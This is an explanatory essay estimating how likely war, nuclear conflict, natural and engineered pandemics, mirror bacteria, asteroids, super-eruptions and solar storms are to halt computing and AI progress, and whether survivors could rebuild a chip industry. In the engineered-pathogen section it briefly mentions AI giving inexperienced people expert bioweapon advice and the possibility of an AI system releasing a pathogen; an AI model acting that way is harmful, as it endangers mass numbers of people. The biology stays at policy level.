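Suppose there is a 35% chance that by 2050 a war or blockade removes Taiwan's chips from the world market. This is a little below Metaculus users' estimate for an invasion by 2035, because Bloomberg Economics considers war unlikely for now. Progress would then stop worldwide only if Intel, Samsung and China's chipmakers stopped improving their chips and programmers everywhere stopped improving AI software. Even 2% seems a high estimate for the chance of that. Multiplying the two gives a 0.7% chance of a halt. There is almost no chance that it would last, because so much of the world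 could rebuild.

A reasonable starting point is the tournament participants' estimate of a 2% chance that a nuclear war kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Whether such a war halted progress worldwide would depend largely on how much its soot cooled the climate. Severe cooling would very likely lead to a halt once the surviving computers wore out, but with little cooling, East Asian factories and researchers might carry on. If half of such wars caused a halt, the chance of a halt from nuclear war by 2050 would be about 1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 10% chance of a nuclear war between great powers by 2043, which would raise the result to 5% if half of those wars also caused a halt.

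How much of that 1% to 5% would be permanent depends on the third factor, whether the survivors could rebuild an industry that makes computers. Extinction needs a separate estimate, and the tournament's median forecasts of its probability by 2100 range from 0.07% to 0.55%.

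## Natural and engineered pandemics

Unlike a nuclear war, even the deadliest pandemic would kill people without destroying chip factories, power stations, data centres or records. Progress in computing would stop only if too few people survived to run these facilities, or if the survivors were too frightened or hungry to go to work.

### How disease could stop chip production

Fear of infection could close a factory sooner than deaths would. If a new disease killed a third of the people it infected, many workers, including some who maintain electricity, water and food supplies, would refuse to share a room with colleagues. Chip factories recover slowly from interruptions. In February 2021, the local utility cut power to Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, because of a winter storm, and the plant took about six weeks to return to normal.

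Managers can protect a few essential workers by isolating them. In spring 2020, more than 30 control-room staff at New York's grid operator lived at their workplace to avoid catching COVID-19. Isolating every farmer, lorry driver and dock worker would be much harder. In the podcast by Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez estimates that if half of all people died, the world's food stocks would feed the rest for about two weeks at most, so farming and transport would have to continue almost without a break. If 99% died, the stocks would last for years.

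Deaths would do more lasting damage if they wiped out a skill. Rodriguez thinks that many chemists with doctorates would survive even if 99% of people died, and that humanity would be certain to lose critical skills only if around 99.99% died. But she was thinking of skills that thousands of people have, whereas some steps in making advanced chips may depend on a handful of specialists.

Suppose, for illustration, that chipmaking needs 100 rare skills, that ten people have each skill, and that everyone has the same independent chance of dying.

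| Share of people who die | Chance of losing a given skill | Chance of losing at least one of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 30% | 1 in 170,000 | 0.06% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 70% | 3% | 94% |
| 90% | 35% | practically certain |

The danger rises steeply at a death rate somewhere between a third and three-quarters of the population. Colleagues infect each other, so deaths would cluster, and a factory could lose a skill at a lower death rate than the table suggests. But the survivors would have manuals, working machines and samples of the product, so they might relearn a lost skill within a few years.

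Having fewer people would not in itself prevent progress in computing. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would leave about as many people as were alive in the mid-1970s, a few years after Intel sold its first processor.

### The Black Death

The Black Death, an epidemic of plague, reached Europe in 1347 and killed between a third and a half of its population in about four years. Plague then returned every decade or so. England's population roughly halved and stayed low for more than a century.

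Some projects never recovered. The builders of a huge extension to Siena's cathedral stopped work around 1348, and its unfinished walls still stand. But technical development in Europe continued. Rulers founded universities in Prague in 1348, Kraków in 1364 and Vienna in 1365. In Padua, Giovanni de' Dondi finished a clock in 1364 that tracked the movements of the planets. By about 1450, when Europe still had far fewer people than before the plague, Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type. Some historians think the shortage of workers even encouraged inventions that saved labour.

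Medieval Europe was better able to survive such losses than the chip industry would be, though. Most people farmed, and a village that lost half of its inhabitants had half as many people to feed. No medieval craft depended on thousands of suppliers on three continents, as chipmaking does. The Black Death is therefore good evidence that losing a third or more of the population doesn't end technical progress in general, but weaker evidence that chipmaking would survive such a loss.

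The Americas suffered even greater losses after 1492. Smallpox, measles and other diseases new to the region, together with war and enslavement, may have killed 80% to 90% of the inhabitants over about a century. The Aztec and Inca states fell, but Europeans were conquering them at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much disease contributed. A repeat is unlikely. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports an argument from the 2022 forecasting tournament that, because people everywhere now mix so much, deaths on that scale would require a pathogen new to all of humanity.

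Plague is much less dangerous now because antibiotics can usually contain it. In October 2026, after reports that a worker at a Siberian laboratory had died of plague, a team of superforecasters gave a 0.7% chance that the disease would kill more than 1,000 people worldwide in the following year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Top Forecasters On The Plague*.

### COVID-19

COVID-19 killed perhaps 15 to 30 million people by the end of 2022, or 0.2% to 0.4% of humanity. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be 25 to 50 times as deadly, so COVID-19 is poor evidence of how mass death would affect computing. It is a fairly good guide to the effects of fear, lockdowns and closed borders. In 2020, when these were widespread, the world economy shrank by about 3%.

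AI research hardly slowed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers could work from home, using data centres that needed few staff. OpenAI published GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, in May 2020, and in November Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, met online that year and received about 40% more papers than in 2019.

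Chip output also grew. TSMC started mass production of its "5-nanometre" chips in 2020, as planned, and worldwide chip sales rose by about 7% that year and 26% the next. In the first three months of 2020, ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, sold about a quarter less than it had forecast because shipments were delayed, but its sales for the whole year rose by 18%. During Shanghai's lockdown in 2022, some chip factories kept running because their workers lived on site.

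The longest disruption was a shortage of chips, mainly older and simpler ones, that lasted roughly from late 2020 to 2023. Carmakers cancelled orders in spring 2020, and by the time they wanted the chips again, makers of computers and other electronics had taken up the capacity. Outbreaks in Malaysia, which packages many of the world's chips, made the shortage worse in 2021. The typical wait for an order rose from about three months to six, and carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than they had planned. Chip designs continued to improve throughout the shortage.

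### How deadly natural pandemics could be

Another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 is quite likely. Gavi's *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study* reports an estimated 23% chance within ten years, and 48% within 25 years, of a pandemic that kills more than 25 million people, or about 2.6% a year. A repeat of COVID-19 would be a disaster, but COVID-19 did not halt progress in computing and AI.

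Worse pandemics are rarer. According to Williams, teams in the tournament most often used history to estimate a 0.3% to 0.35% yearly chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity. At that rate, the chance of such a pandemic by 2100 would be 20% to 24%. The median forecasts for natural diseases were much lower, at 3.6% for superforecasters and 8.1% for biology specialists, mostly because vaccines, antibiotics and better public health have made people less likely to die of disease.

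A natural disease is also unlikely to kill everyone. One that kills quickly gives its victims less time to infect others, and people's immune systems vary enough that some usually survive. In October 2026, a commission of 35 experts published a list of 17 global threats in *The Lancet*. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that the commission identified only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI as threats that could cause extinction.

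### Engineered pathogens

The record of natural diseases is less reassuring about pathogens that people have altered to make them more dangerous. Someone could release such a pathogen deliberately, or it could escape from a laboratory.

The main obstacle to making biological weapons so far has been skill. Clancy cites a 2014 book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that biological weapons programmes have struggled more with the laboratory work than with getting materials. AI could make skill less of an obstacle by giving inexperienced people expert advice.

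*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist estimated the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but TIME reported in July 2025 that AI systems had done so by April.

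A model can pass a written test without being able to help someone in a laboratory. A later randomised trial measured how much access to language models improved people's practical laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters predicted the trial's results better than biosecurity and virology specialists did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The fivefold increase from 2025 therefore looks too high as an estimate of how much AI had raised the risk by then, though AI has improved a great deal since.

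Many tournament forecasters also doubted that anyone would want such a weapon. A state can't aim a contagious disease, which may spread back and kill its own people, and bombs are easier to control. This argument is strong for most governments, but it is weak for a group that wants to kill everybody and doesn't apply to accidents.

Governments have begun to restrict the riskiest research. In July 2026, the *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* from ASPR, the US health department's emergency preparedness agency, barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous. The ban also covers recreating the 1918 influenza virus (Wain-Hobson, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*).

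### Mirror bacteria

A footnote in the same policy forbids federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms", a possible danger that few people had heard of before December 2024.

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. Chemists have made individual mirror molecules for decades, because they break down slowly and could be useful as drugs.

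Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that scientists should not create mirror bacteria. The group had 38 members in nine countries, according to the genetics institute JCVI, and published a 300-page technical report with the warning. Some members had previously hoped to create mirror organisms themselves.

They were concerned because immune defences work by shape. Immune cells recognise an invading microbe when its molecules fit their receptors, and enzymes break the microbe down when they fit its parts. A mirror molecule often fits neither, much as a left hand does not fit a right glove. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* compares this to left-handed glucose, which people can taste but cannot digest. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply inside the body without triggering the usual immune response.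 The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might also struggle to attack mirror bacteria, which could then spread in soil and water.

McCarty and Moorhouse report in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* the group's view that mirror bacteria could drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. An ordinary pandemic doesn't infect crops and usually subsides as people become immune. A mirror bacterium that infected crops and lived in the soil could keep the survivors hungry for generations, which would make it much harder to restart a chip industry.

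All this is inferred from known biology, because no mirror bacterium exists to study. Such a bacterium would find fewer usable nutrients, which would slow its growth. British government advisers have also said that its reversed molecules might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Michael Kay, a biochemist who worked on the warning, said there was too little information to estimate the risk definitively, as IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* reports.

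There is more agreement on what to do. Scientists have since discussed mirror organisms at meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, quotes the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who support some gain-of-function research but concluded in June 2026 that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh any benefits. *Mirror Life* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, argues that prevention is the only reliable defence because the first living mirror organism may be impossible to contain.

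The American funding rule is a start, but it does not cover private funding or other countries. In the same week, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policies on the subject. There is still time to agree on some, because the 2024 group thought the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. That estimate came before the rapid progress of AI in 2025 and 2026, so the actual time could be shorter.

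### What the forecasters expect

The 2022 tournament asked separately about natural and engineered diseases. Williams gives these median probabilities for the period to 2100:

| Outcome | Cause | Biology specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years | natural | 0.85% | 1% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years | engineered | 3% | 0.8% |
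| Extinction | natural | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Extinction | engineered | 1% | 0.01% |

Specialists and superforecasters nearly agree about natural pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity, but they differ by a factor of 100 about extinction from an engineered one. Specialists thought an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity was three times as likely as one that caused extinction, while superforecasters thought it was 80 times as likely. This suggests that they disagree mostly about whether an engineered pandemic that bad would go on to kill nearly everyone.

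Neither set of figures is very reliable. Only seven biology specialists answered the final survey, and their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, which is hard to reconcile with their overall estimates. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates to particular causes, or may have had other causes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The tournament's short-range results also do not show which group to trust.

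Most older estimates are closer to the specialists' estimates. Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics is about three times the specialists' figure, though it covers any existential catastrophe, not just extinction. His estimate for natural pandemics is one in 10,000, the same as theirs.

### Could isolated groups escape?

The case for the superforecasters' lower figure is that a disease may not reach isolated people. In November 1918, a ship from Auckland brought influenza to Western Samoa, and about a fifth of the population died. The governor of American Samoa, less than 100 miles away, kept infected ships out, and nobody there died of it. Several Pacific islands also avoided COVID-19 for more than a year. Some people are always on remote islands, in submarines and at Antarctic research stations.

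An attacker could release several pathogens together. A community that escaped one might not escape the others, and people who survived one infection could die of another. If the diseases spread before anyone noticed, islands might close their ports too late.

This makes extinction easier to imagine, but the risks do not simply multiply. An island that closes its port in time keeps out any number of diseases carried by people. The attacker would also need several extremely dangerous pathogens, and making even one has been too difficult for most weapons programmes. A figure between the two groups' estimates seems reasonable, perhaps a few tenths of a percent by 2100. Mirror bacteria would weaken the case for isolation much more, because they might reach an island without a human carrier.

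Isolated survivors would prevent extinction, but a few thousand islanders could not run a chip industry. Progress would stop at least until their descendants could rebuild one.

### From the chance of a pandemic to the chance of a halt

The chance that a natural pandemic kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 is about 1%, which is the first factor in the three-factor estimate. The second factor, the chance that such a pandemic then halts progress worldwide, is probably small. Europe's technical development survived a proportional loss three to five times as large, and survivors of a new pandemic would still have their factories. If one in 20 such pandemics stopped both chipmaking and AI research everywhere, the chance of a halt would be 0.05%.

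An engineered pandemic could be much deadlier, so one in five seems a fairer guess for the second factor. Multiplying this by the superforecasters' 0.8% gives a 0.16% chance of a halt. The specialists' 3% includes a 1% chance of extinction, which must be counted separately, and the remaining 2% gives a 0.4% chance of a halt. Adding natural pandemics brings the total to between about 0.2% and 0.45% by 2100.

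A good part of that risk falls before 2050. Clancy collected forecasts for engineered diseases that kill more than 1% of humanity, in which specialists placed nearly four-fifths of the century's risk before 2050 and superforecasters placed a little over a third. If the risk of a pandemic halting progress is spread over the century in the same way, the chance of it happening by 2050 is roughly 0.1% to 0.3%, compared with 1% to 5% for nuclear war. Extinction adds between 0.01% and 1% by 2100. The forecasters gave these figures two years before the warning about mirror bacteria, so probably few of them considered that danger.

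## Asteroids, volcanic eruptions and solar storms

An asteroid impact was the third disaster on Harris's list, and scientists know its probability far better than that of a war or an engineered pandemic. Astronomers can count asteroids, and geologists can date the ash from old eruptions. For natural hazards, the first of the three factors is therefore based mostly on measurement, although the second is still a guess.

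### How often asteroids hit the Earth

To estimate an impact rate, astronomers work out how many asteroids of a given size come near the Earth, including undetected ones, and how often an average one would hit. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, estimated that there are about 20,000 near-Earth asteroids more than 140 metres across and about 830 more than a kilometre across. Tricarico (2016), in *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations*, had estimated about 920 over a kilometre. The first three rows of this table use the rates from *NEOMOD 3*, and the last uses the figure that Ord quotes.

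| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Chance in an average century |
|---|---|---|
| over 140 m | 19,000 to 24,000 years | 1 in 200 |
| over 1 km | 570,000 to 660,000 years | 1 in 6,000 |
| over 5 km | about 33 million years | 1 in 330,000 |
| over 10 km | about 150 million years | 1 in 1.5 million |

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, used a more direct method. They simulated the orbits of five million invented asteroids for 150 years, and three hit the Earth. Scaled to the real population, this gives one impact by an object over 140 metres every 11,000 years, about twice the rate in the table. With only three hits, the difference could easily be chance. They also note that Ernst Öpik estimated in 1958 that objects of this size hit about once every 22,000 years, which is almost exactly the modern figure in the table.

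The models are less accurate for small objects. *NEOMOD 2* (2023) estimates that a 10-metre asteroid hits Earth every 17 years, while satellite records of explosions in the atmosphere suggest one every ten years. But asteroids of this size don't threaten civilisation.

The coming century is safer than an average one because astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre across, and none of those has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth in that period. The remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5%, so the chance of an impact is about 1 in 120,000, compared with 1 in 6,000 in an average century. Nugent and colleagues cite estimates that surveys have found between 38% and 55% of objects over 140 metres, so the chance of an impact by one of these falls by only about half.

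These figures leave out comets that spend most of their time far from the Sun and might be detected only months before impact. These comets hit the Earth less often than asteroids, but with most large asteroids ruled out as threats, they could make up a good part of the remaining risk.

### How large an asteroid would have to be

An asteroid 140 metres across could devastate a region. A much larger one would throw dust and sulphur into the stratosphere, and debris falling back through the air could start fires on several continents. Harvests would then fail for lack of sunlight, as they might after a nuclear war.

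The one-kilometre threshold that researchers often use for global effects may be too low. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites work suggesting that the impact of a one-kilometre asteroid would fall short of a global catastrophe. According to the same work, impacts that seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years, a chance of about 1 in 150,000 per century, without accounting for the asteroids already found.

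A smaller asteroid would do little direct harm to computing unless it hit a place critical to the industry, such as Taiwan. Taiwan covers about one 14,000th of the Earth's surface, so the chance of an object over 140 metres landing on it is about 1 in 3 million in an average century. A small impact might also do harm indirectly, if a government mistook it for a nuclear attack and retaliated.

People may also be able to prevent an impact. In 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into an asteroid's moon about 150 metres across and changed the moon's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second. A change that small shifts an object's position by only about 82 kilometres in a year, so the push has to come years or decades before the expected impact. A kilometre-wide asteroid has about 300 times the mass and would need a far bigger push.

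### How often super-eruptions happen

Tracking cannot rule out a volcanic eruption a century ahead. Volcanologists calculate an eruption's magnitude by taking the base-10 logarithm of the mass it throws out, in kilograms, and subtracting 7. A super-eruption has a magnitude of 8 or more, which means it throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, had a magnitude of 7 and threw out about a tenth of that mass.

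Estimates of how often super-eruptions happen vary widely. A 2004 study estimated that they happen once every 45,000 to 714,000 years on average. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) estimates once every 17,000 years, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years.

Much of the gap comes from eruptions missing from the geological record. The 2004 study counted 42 super-eruptions over 36 million years, but erosion or later deposits have probably hidden many others from that period. Rougier and colleagues looked only at the last 100,000 years and fitted a smooth curve through eruptions of all sizes above magnitude 4.5. The curve suggests that geologists have found only four of about a dozen eruptions between magnitude 7.5 and 8.5. Rougier and colleagues concede that eight missing eruptions seems a lot. If those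 eruptions never happened, super-eruptions are rarer than once in 17,000 years.

Large eruptions leave layers of sulphate in Antarctic ice, which provide a partial check on the estimate by Rougier's team of one eruption of at least magnitude 7 every 1,200 years. In *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023) counted 75 layers thick enough to suggest an eruption of that size, or one every 2,700 years. A single site in Antarctica may miss some eruptions, since the amount of sulphate that reaches it depends on the volcano's latitude and how much sulphur it releases. The rate stayed nearly constant even as ice ages came and went, so the past average is probably a fair guide to the next century.

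If super-eruptions happen every 17,000 years on average, the chance of one is about 0.6% per century. Based on the 2004 figures, it would be between 0.01% and 0.2%.

### How much the planet would cool

Volcanoes cool the planet by releasing sulphur dioxide, which forms sunlight-reflecting droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere. Climate models of super-eruptions produce global cooling ranging from about 2°C to more than 8°C. McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024), in *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?*, traced most of this variation to the size of the droplets. A tonne of sulphur reflects less sunlight in large droplets than in small ones, and large droplets also trap more of the heat leaving the Earth.

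The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, in the Philippines, is the largest whose droplets have been measured with instruments. Its droplets had a typical radius of about 0.55 micrometres. An eruption with 111 times as much sulphur dioxide might produce 111 times as many droplets of the same size, or it might produce the same number of droplets, each with 111 times the volume and so 4.8 times the radius, or 2.6 micrometres. Between these extremes, the simulations gave anything from drastic cooling to slight warming.

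To narrow the range, McGraw and colleagues turned to the 1257 eruption of Samalas, in Indonesia, which released nearly seven times as much sulphur dioxide as Pinatubo. Tree rings suggest that northern lands cooled by only about 1°C in summer, and the simulations matched this only if the droplets had grown considerably. Extending that growth to super-eruptions, they concluded that global cooling would probably not exceed 1.5°C, however much sulphur was released, and that more than 5°C was highly unlikely. This is a long extrapolation from two much smaller eruptions, so the upper figure still deserves some weight.

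Evidence from the largest eruption of the last two million years also suggests limited effects. Toba, in Indonesia, erupted about 74,000 years ago with a magnitude of around 9, and some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped out humanity. In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) studied mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, where a new layer forms every year. Just above Toba's ash, they found signs of drought and deeper mixing of the water, which happens when the surface cools. These effects lasted less than two years. From the strength of the mixing, they estimate cooling of about 0.5°C, and no more than 1°C.

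Evidence from one lake is not enough to establish what happened across the whole planet. People at the time also lived by hunting and gathering, while eight billion people now depend on each year's harvest. The nearest modern comparison is the eruption of Tambora, which led to failed crops and food riots in Europe in 1816 but did not interrupt the Industrial Revolution.

According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a super-eruption at about 0.01% over the next hundred years. If the chance of a super-eruption is 0.6% per century, his estimate implies that about one in 60 would cause an existential catastrophe. The estimate predates the newer work on droplets and Toba, and now looks rather high.

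### How a solar storm damages a power grid

Solar storms are much more common than super-eruptions, and hunter-gatherers would hardly have noticed them. A storm begins when the Sun throws out a cloud of magnetised gas. If the cloud reaches the Earth, usually one to three days later, it disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field creates a voltage along the ground. If the voltage is 5 volts per kilometre, a 200-kilometre power line has 1,000 volts across it. If the line and its transformers have a total resistance of 5 ohms, a current of 200 amps flows.

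Engineers design transformers for alternating current, which goes through 50 or 60 cycles a second. The storm's current changes over minutes, so it acts on a transformer almost like direct current. It magnetises the iron core in one direction, until during part of every cycle the core can't be magnetised any further. The magnetic field then spreads into the surrounding metal and heats it, which can ruin the insulation. The transformer also draws extra current, which lowers the grid's voltage.

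The drop in voltage may save most of the transformers, because it can make the grid shut down before they overheat. In March 1989, a solar storm cut power to six million people in Quebec in about 90 seconds, but most had it back within nine hours. The same storm wrecked a large transformer at a nuclear power station in New Jersey.

The strongest solar storm on record struck in September 1859. It drove such strong currents through telegraph lines that some operators got electric shocks. Operators in Boston and Portland disconnected their batteries and exchanged messages for about two hours on the storm's current alone. There were no power grids then, so the storm provides no direct evidence of how many modern transformers would fail in a storm of that size.

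Experts disagree about how much damage an extreme solar storm would do to power grids. In 2008, a report from the US National Academies included an estimate that such a storm could damage more than 300 large American transformers and leave 130 million people without power, and that full recovery could take four to ten years. In 2012, the organisation that sets reliability standards for North American grids judged that a voltage collapse, followed by a blackout, was more likely than widespread transformer damage. Large transformers are slow to replace, so power would probably return much sooner if most of them survived.

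Even the worse outcome would probably not stop chipmaking worldwide. The currents are usually strongest towards the magnetic poles, and Taiwan and South Korea are far from both. Chips in data centres would survive, because a solar storm does its damage through long wires and lacks the fast pulse of a nuclear explosion. Factories without electricity would lose weeks or months of production, and data centres in North America and northern Europe might lose power, but engineers elsewhere would keep working.

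Published estimates of the chance of another solar storm like the one in 1859 range from about 1% to 12% per decade, or roughly 10% to 70% per century. Far stronger storms are possible. Tree rings from the year 774 contain a jump in radioactive carbon that probably came from a burst of solar particles many times larger than any measured by modern instruments. Such bursts seem to happen about once in a thousand years, and nobody knows how one would affect a power grid.

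### What human survival says about unknown dangers

The argument from human survival that supports Ord's low figures for natural risks also covers any natural dangers that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used it to set an upper limit on the total risk of extinction from natural causes. If the risk of extinction is *m* per year, the chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−*mT*).

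| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in a million |

A yearly extinction risk much above 1 in 87,000 is therefore hard to reconcile with how long humans have survived, and one above 1 in 14,000 is almost impossible. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, makes the limit ten times stricter, since even a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 would leave only a 10% chance of surviving that long.

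One objection to this calculation is that humanity's long survival might reflect luck rather than safety, since nobody would be around to do the calculation if humanity had died out early.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that a species that survived a high extinction risk by luck would usually have a short history when it developed science. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 and the yearly chance of developing science were 1 in a million. Nearly every such species would die out before developing science, and the rare exceptions would develop it after about 1,000 years on average. Humans had existed for much longer than that when they developed it. In this model, the bias raises the limit by less than a factor of two.

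The reply fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because any species that develops it will then have survived that long, however high its risk of extinction. The paper argues that such a fixed timetable is implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe, so the pace clearly varied. Other species provide separate evidence that doesn't depend on humans having been lucky. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains only about 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

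The limit does not cover the collapse of industrial society, which has existed for only about 250 of those 200,000 years. By the same formula, a society with a collapse risk of 1 in 109 per year, or about 60% per century, would still have a 10% chance of lasting 250 years. Industrial society's survival so far is therefore almost no reassurance, and the measured rates of particular hazards are a much better guide to the risk.

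### From natural hazards to the chance of a halt

The table's chances of a worldwide halt are guesses. For super-eruptions, the guess is 5% because the higher estimates of cooling may be right.

| Event | Chance by 2050 | Chance that it halts progress worldwide | Chance of a halt by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered asteroid over 1 km | 0.0002% | 25% | 0.00005% |
| Super-eruption | 0.14% | 5% | 0.007% |
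| Solar storm like that of 1859 | 2% to 26% | 0.1% | 0.002% to 0.03% |

The estimated chance that asteroids, volcanic eruptions or solar storms would permanently stop progress is between 0.01% and 0.03% in total, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for pandemics and 1% to 5% for nuclear war. Harris's asteroid adds almost nothing to that total. The figure for solar storms is the least certain, because such a storm is likely and the figure depends almost entirely on a guess that one in a thousand would stop progress permanently.

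Natural extinction, which should be listed separately, is also a small risk. The stricter upper limit based on how long humans have survived is 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01% per century. Man-made risks can easily exceed that. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if a nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their loosest limit of 1 in 14,000 per year.

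If something else halted progress, natural hazards could still make the halt permanent by killing the survivors before they recovered. In the podcast by Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez guesses that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most. Over 2,000 years, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to about 2%, and 1 in 870,000 to about 0.2%. Scattered survivors with simple tools would live much as early humans did, so the survival record is a reasonable guide to their chances.

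## Whether survivors would rebuild computing after a collapse

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could leave its survivors without a chip industry. Progress would then stop permanently only if neither they nor their descendants ever rebuilt one. The chance that they never would is the third factor in the three-factor estimate, and the hardest to estimate because no industrial society has ever had to start again. Bostrom points out that every collapse in history was local, and that other advanced societies continued from where the collapsed one had stopped.

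People also mean different things by recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask whether people could still preserve or restore a viable future, with or without today's technologies. A world with good farms, hospitals and railways would probably pass that test, but without chips it could not restart progress in computing.

### What survivors would need

A pandemic would leave machines and buildings standing, and a nuclear war might spare whole countries. Rodriguez chose to study a worse case in a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020. In her scenario, the survivors lose both farming and industry and live by hunting and gathering, but they would still inherit a good deal from the civilization that collapsed.

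| Need | What would be left | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| People | scattered groups that could grow | most specialists |
| Food | seeds of high-yielding crops | factory-made fertiliser, fuel for tractors |
| Energy | rivers, wind, forests, some surface coal | the easiest oil and gas, working power stations |
| Materials | steel, copper and aluminium in ruins | the richest ores |
| Knowledge | books, machines to copy | skills that people learn by practice |
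| Institutions | memories of laws, markets and science | governments and long-distance trade |

Humanity could survive with far fewer people than a chip industry needs. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates of the smallest viable population ranging from 150 to 40,000. The world had nearly four billion people when Intel sold its first processor, and nobody knows how much smaller a population could have made one.

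If 10 million people survived and their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would reach four billion in about 600 years. At 0.04% a year, the average growth rate between 10,000 BC and AD 1700 according to the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, they would need about 15,000 years. Rodriguez expects faster growth than in early history because survivors who know about germs can dig latrines, boil water and make soap. They can also treat diarrhoea, historically a major cause of death, with a drink of clean water, sugar and salt.

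Food matters most at the start. People invented farming independently in several regions after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, so Rodriguez expects it to return within years wherever the climate allows. She sees a danger that a population could get stuck barely feeding itself, with few people to think of better methods and nobody willing to risk the harvest on an experiment. Fertiliser could also be a problem. Baum and colleagues think the accessible deposits of phosphorus will be largely used up, while Rodriguez thinks enough remains for several centuries. Survivors could use manure and crushed bones at first.

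### From farming to electricity

With good tools, manure and crop rotation, one farm worker could feed five other people, who would be free to make things. Rodriguez bases much of her account of the next steps on *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's book about rebuilding civilisation. Dartnell supervised her research.

Many steps in rebuilding industry make the next one easier. Survivors could fire clay bricks over wood, build a kiln from them, and use it to bake bricks that withstand more heat. A hot kiln also makes glass, and quicklime for mortar. Wood baked in a sealed metal box gives off vapours that condense into solvents, fuel and pitch. In the 1980s, a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and hobbyists have since done the same many times.

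Leftover tools and parts could save survivors a great deal of time. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, because a toolmaker needs one accurate screw to cut another. Survivors could take one from an abandoned workshop.

Generating electricity is easier than its late arrival in history suggests. A magnet spinning inside a coil of wire produces a current, and a water wheel or windmill can turn the magnet. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. That would light a village, but it is only slightly more than the roughly 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year it takes to support an average European. An industrial economy would need a huge number of windmills or some large dams.

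### From electricity to chips

The history of electronics gives a rough idea of how long survivors might take to get from electric power to processors. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, Bell Labs made the first transistor in 1947, and Intel released its first microprocessor in 1971. That took 89 years without a known goal to work toward.

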